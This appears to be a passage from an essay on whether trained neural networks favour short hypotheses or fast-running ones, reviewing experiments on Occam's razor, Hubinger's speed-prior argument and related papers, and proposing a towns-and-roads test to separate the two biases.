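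To test this, the researchers trained the same kind of network in two ways, one to predict the answer for a new point, as in ordinary training, and the other to give the answer for a point it had already seen. A narrow connection between the part that read the examples and the part that answered stopped the second version from just copying the answer. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a simple curve, the second version fitted a much wigglier curve than necessary, while the first stayed close to the true one. The difference disappeared with plenty of examples. As in the flower-bed study, the networks favoured simplicity when it improved their training scores.

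Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave networks a choice between classes of hypothesis. They trained transformers on random strings from two kinds of source. In the simple kind, the probabilities for each symbol depended on the symbol before it, and in the complex kind they depended on the previous three. The complex class includes the simple one as a special case, so it can fit any string at least as well, but it has many more probabilities to estimate. With three symbols, it has 27 × 2 = 54 free probabilities, while the simple class has 3 × 2 = 6. After training, the networks used statistics on pairs of symbols for strings from the simple source, and on groups of four for strings from the complex one.

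Deora and colleagues explain this with the same averaging that penalises the line-shaped flower bed. Most settings of the 54 probabilities would produce strings quite unlike a simple one, so the complex class gives a simple string a low probability on average. Both classes appeared equally often in training, and applying the penalty made the network's predictions more accurate. They also tested GPT-4, which had not been trained on their problems. The examples they gave it fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits", and GPT-4 consistently followed the simpler rule.

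GPT-4 did badly on another unfamiliar problem, a version of the game Mastermind in which a player works out a hidden code of eight digits, each from 1 to 6, from the scores of random guesses. Elmoznino and colleagues gave it examples from the game, and it predicted new scores worse than a method that ignored the guesses and used only how often each score had come up. Small networks trained on the game did much better. The code takes only 21 bits to state and scoring a guess against it is quick, but the code is hard to find among about 1.7 million possibilities. A hypothesis can therefore be short and quick to use but too hard for a network to find in one pass. A model that could write out its working might do better.

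In these experiments, the simpler hypothesis is also at least as easy to compute. Looking up one previous symbol takes no more work than looking up three, a straight line needs fewer multiplications than a curve with many bends, and copying one bit is easier than counting three. The same was true of the experiments on human explanation. A search that selected only for speed could have made the same choices, so the results cannot show whether a network would pick a simpler hypothesis over a faster one.

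### Colliding spheres and slow programs

In Hubinger's example of the colliding spheres, the shorter hypothesis is the slower one. With 1,000 spheres, the general rule, which checks every pair, has to make

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

checks at every moment. If each sphere has about ten near neighbours, a rule that checks only neighbours makes about 5,000, a hundred times fewer. But it has to specify which spheres count as neighbours, so its description is longer. The two rules make identical predictions until the spheres mix, so an experimenter could train a network on spheres that stay apart, then let them mix and see which collisions it predicts.

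*Musings on the Speed Prior* includes the reply that training data with enough mixing would teach the general rule even to a learner with a speed bias. The test therefore works only if mixing never occurs in training. It also needs a network that can save computation by checking only neighbours. A transformer that receives each sphere as a separate item can't, because it compares every pair of items in each layer, whether or not it uses the results.

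A similar confusion affects the essay's argument from network size. As researchers enlarge a network, its errors on new data often fall, rise to a peak when the network is just big enough to fit its training data, and then fall again. Hubinger took this as evidence that choosing the fastest network that fits the data gives poor results, since smaller networks need less computation. A commenter objected that these experiments vary the width of the layers, which hardly affects how long a network takes to run. A test of speed bias should instead vary the number of steps that must run in sequence.

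Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, come closest to this. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, so that short programs came up more often than long ones. They ran each program for at most 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict the symbols it printed. Larger networks predicted better, and errors rose with program length.

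The 1,000-step limit is only a cap, so a program that runs for 900 steps counts as much as one of the same length that runs for nine. The best possible predictor for this data would therefore rank programs that finish in time by length alone. An actual network may be unable to do this. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that imitating the programs directly would take a network about as deep as the number of steps, though it could be shallower if the calculation allows shortcuts. Sorting the errors by running time, among programs of equal length, would show whether the networks handle slow programs worse than fast ones, but not which they prefer when a slow program and a fast one both fit the data.

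The data came from a source that favoured short programs, and the networks learned that bias, so their success on such data also doesn't prove that short hypotheses are better in general. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on the theory behind this work, examines the claim that the theory gives Occam's razor a foundation, and points out that no learning method works well on all data.

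### A test that could decide the question

An experiment that could settle whether trained networks prefer short hypotheses or fast ones needs two hypotheses that fit the same examples equally well, one short but slow to compute and the other long but fast. It also needs a new case for which the two give different outputs. One possible design follows.

Each prompt describes a map of 64 towns. Every town is in one of three regions and has a flag in one of four colours and a one-way road to another town. The prompt then gives a colour as the answer for each of three example towns, one from each region, and asks for the answer for a fourth town. Two kinds of rule could have produced the answers.

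- The travel rule: start at the town, follow the roads a fixed number of times, from 1 to 16, and give the colour of the flag where you arrive.
- The region rule: each region has its own answer, and every town in the region gets that colour.

Choosing a journey length takes 4 bits because there are 16 options, while choosing one of four colours for each of three regions takes 6 bits. The region rule can fit any three answers, so the experimenters only need to pick maps where exactly one journey length also fits those answers and the two rules give different colours for the fourth town.

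| Rule | Length | Steps in sequence | Levin's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 1 road | 4 bits | 1 | 4 |
| Follow 4 roads | 4 bits | 4 | 6 |
| Follow 16 roads | 4 bits | 16 | 8 |
| Use the region's colour | 6 bits | 1 | 6 |

The travel rule is the same length for every journey, so the experimenters can vary its running time alone. A search that prefers the shortest rule always picks the travel rule. A search that follows Levin's measure picks it for journeys of fewer than four roads and switches to the region rule for longer ones. The journey length at which a real network switches would show how much running time outweighs a two-bit saving in rule length, which nobody has measured.

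The networks would train on prompts with enough examples to settle which rule applies, with both kinds of rule and all journey lengths equally common. The ambiguous prompts would appear only in the test. Each travel rule has a prior chance of 1 in 16 and each region rule 1 in 64, so the odds on an ambiguous prompt are 4 to 1 for the travel rule, or 80 per cent, whatever the journey length. A result near 80 per cent at every journey length would therefore mean that the network's choice doesn't depend on running time.

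The experimenters would first have to check that long journeys are slow for the network. It might combine roads in pairs, as the small transformers probably did with rotations, and cover sixteen roads in four rounds. The experimenters could train networks with different numbers of layers on travel puzzles alone, as He and colleagues did with their puzzle, to measure how many layers each journey needs, and then use that number in place of the number of roads. They should also test only journeys that the network can complete when the examples leave no doubt about which rule applies. Otherwise, the network might choose the region rule only because it couldn't apply the other one.

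The researchers would vary the cap on computation by changing the number of layers. To add a penalty for computation, they would let the network repeat a block of layers any number of times before answering, and lower its score for each repetition. The penalty per repetition would be zero for some networks, small for others and large for the rest.

If the share of travel answers stayed level as journeys got longer, even when training heavily penalised computation, the network's search would have kept a preference for short rules. That would be a sound example for the possibility claim, without an analogy with physicists. If the share fell gradually with journey length, and fell faster when the penalty was higher, the network would have inherited the speed bias. The same result in many kinds of network would be strong evidence against the tendency claim. If the share stayed level and then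 dropped just before the longest journey the network could finish, the cap would probably be the cause, because it leaves too little time to both find a rule and use it.

A low overall share of travel answers would be harder to interpret. To use the region rule, a transformer only has to find the example town in the same region and copy its answer, and transformers are good at copying. A network might therefore favour the region rule even when the journey is a single road. This problem affects every journey length and every charge equally, so changes between conditions are better evidence than the overall share.

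The basic version doesn't test Hubinger's claim that a search under time pressure stops at whatever is easiest to specify. The network has to make the journeys to discover that a travel rule fits, so finding the rule takes at least as long as using it. A second version could separate the two stages by having the network first state a rule and then apply it to a hundred new towns, with a separate time penalty for each stage. Penalizing only the first stage would make the network like a programmer who is rushed to write a program but can let it run for as long as it needs. Penalizing only the second stage would test whether a direct penalty on the chosen rule makes the search favour fast rules.

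One trained network would not be enough, even if it made almost no mistakes in training. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a predictor with a good average score can still make large errors in rare cases. They compare a perfect predictor with one that falls short of it by a small amount η, measured in bits over all the training data. The extra error is at most a small multiple of η on average across the situations in training, but in a single situation that had probability w in training, it can be as large as a constant times η ÷ w. If η is a thousandth of a bit and w is one in a million, η ÷ w is 1,000.

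In their proof, they alter a perfect predictor so that it goes wrong only after an opening that almost never occurs. Its average score hardly changes, but in a situation that always begins with that opening, it is wrong for a long time. An ambiguous map is an opening that the networks in this test would never have seen in training, so two networks with equally good scores could treat it in opposite ways. The experimenters would therefore need to train many networks from different random starting points, as Piasini and colleagues did with their 50. If the networks disagreed widely, the training process would not have determined a preference.

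It would also help to examine the networks' internal values, because a network's answer can differ from what its look-ahead has found, as it did in the chess puzzles. Researchers could check whether these values represent the towns along the journey when the network gives the region's colour. If they do, the network has run the slow rule and discarded the result; otherwise, it may never have run the rule.

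People could do the same puzzle. In the program-writing experiments a robot carried out the extra steps, but here participants would have to follow the roads themselves. One group could work in their heads against a clock, and another could have pencil, paper and an afternoon. If people chose the travel rule on paper but the region rule in their heads, scientists' preference for slow theories would depend partly on having the time and tools to use them, and the fair comparison for a physicist would be a network with a long chain of thought. If people chose the travel rule even in a hurry, a network confined to one pass would be a closer match to the physicist.
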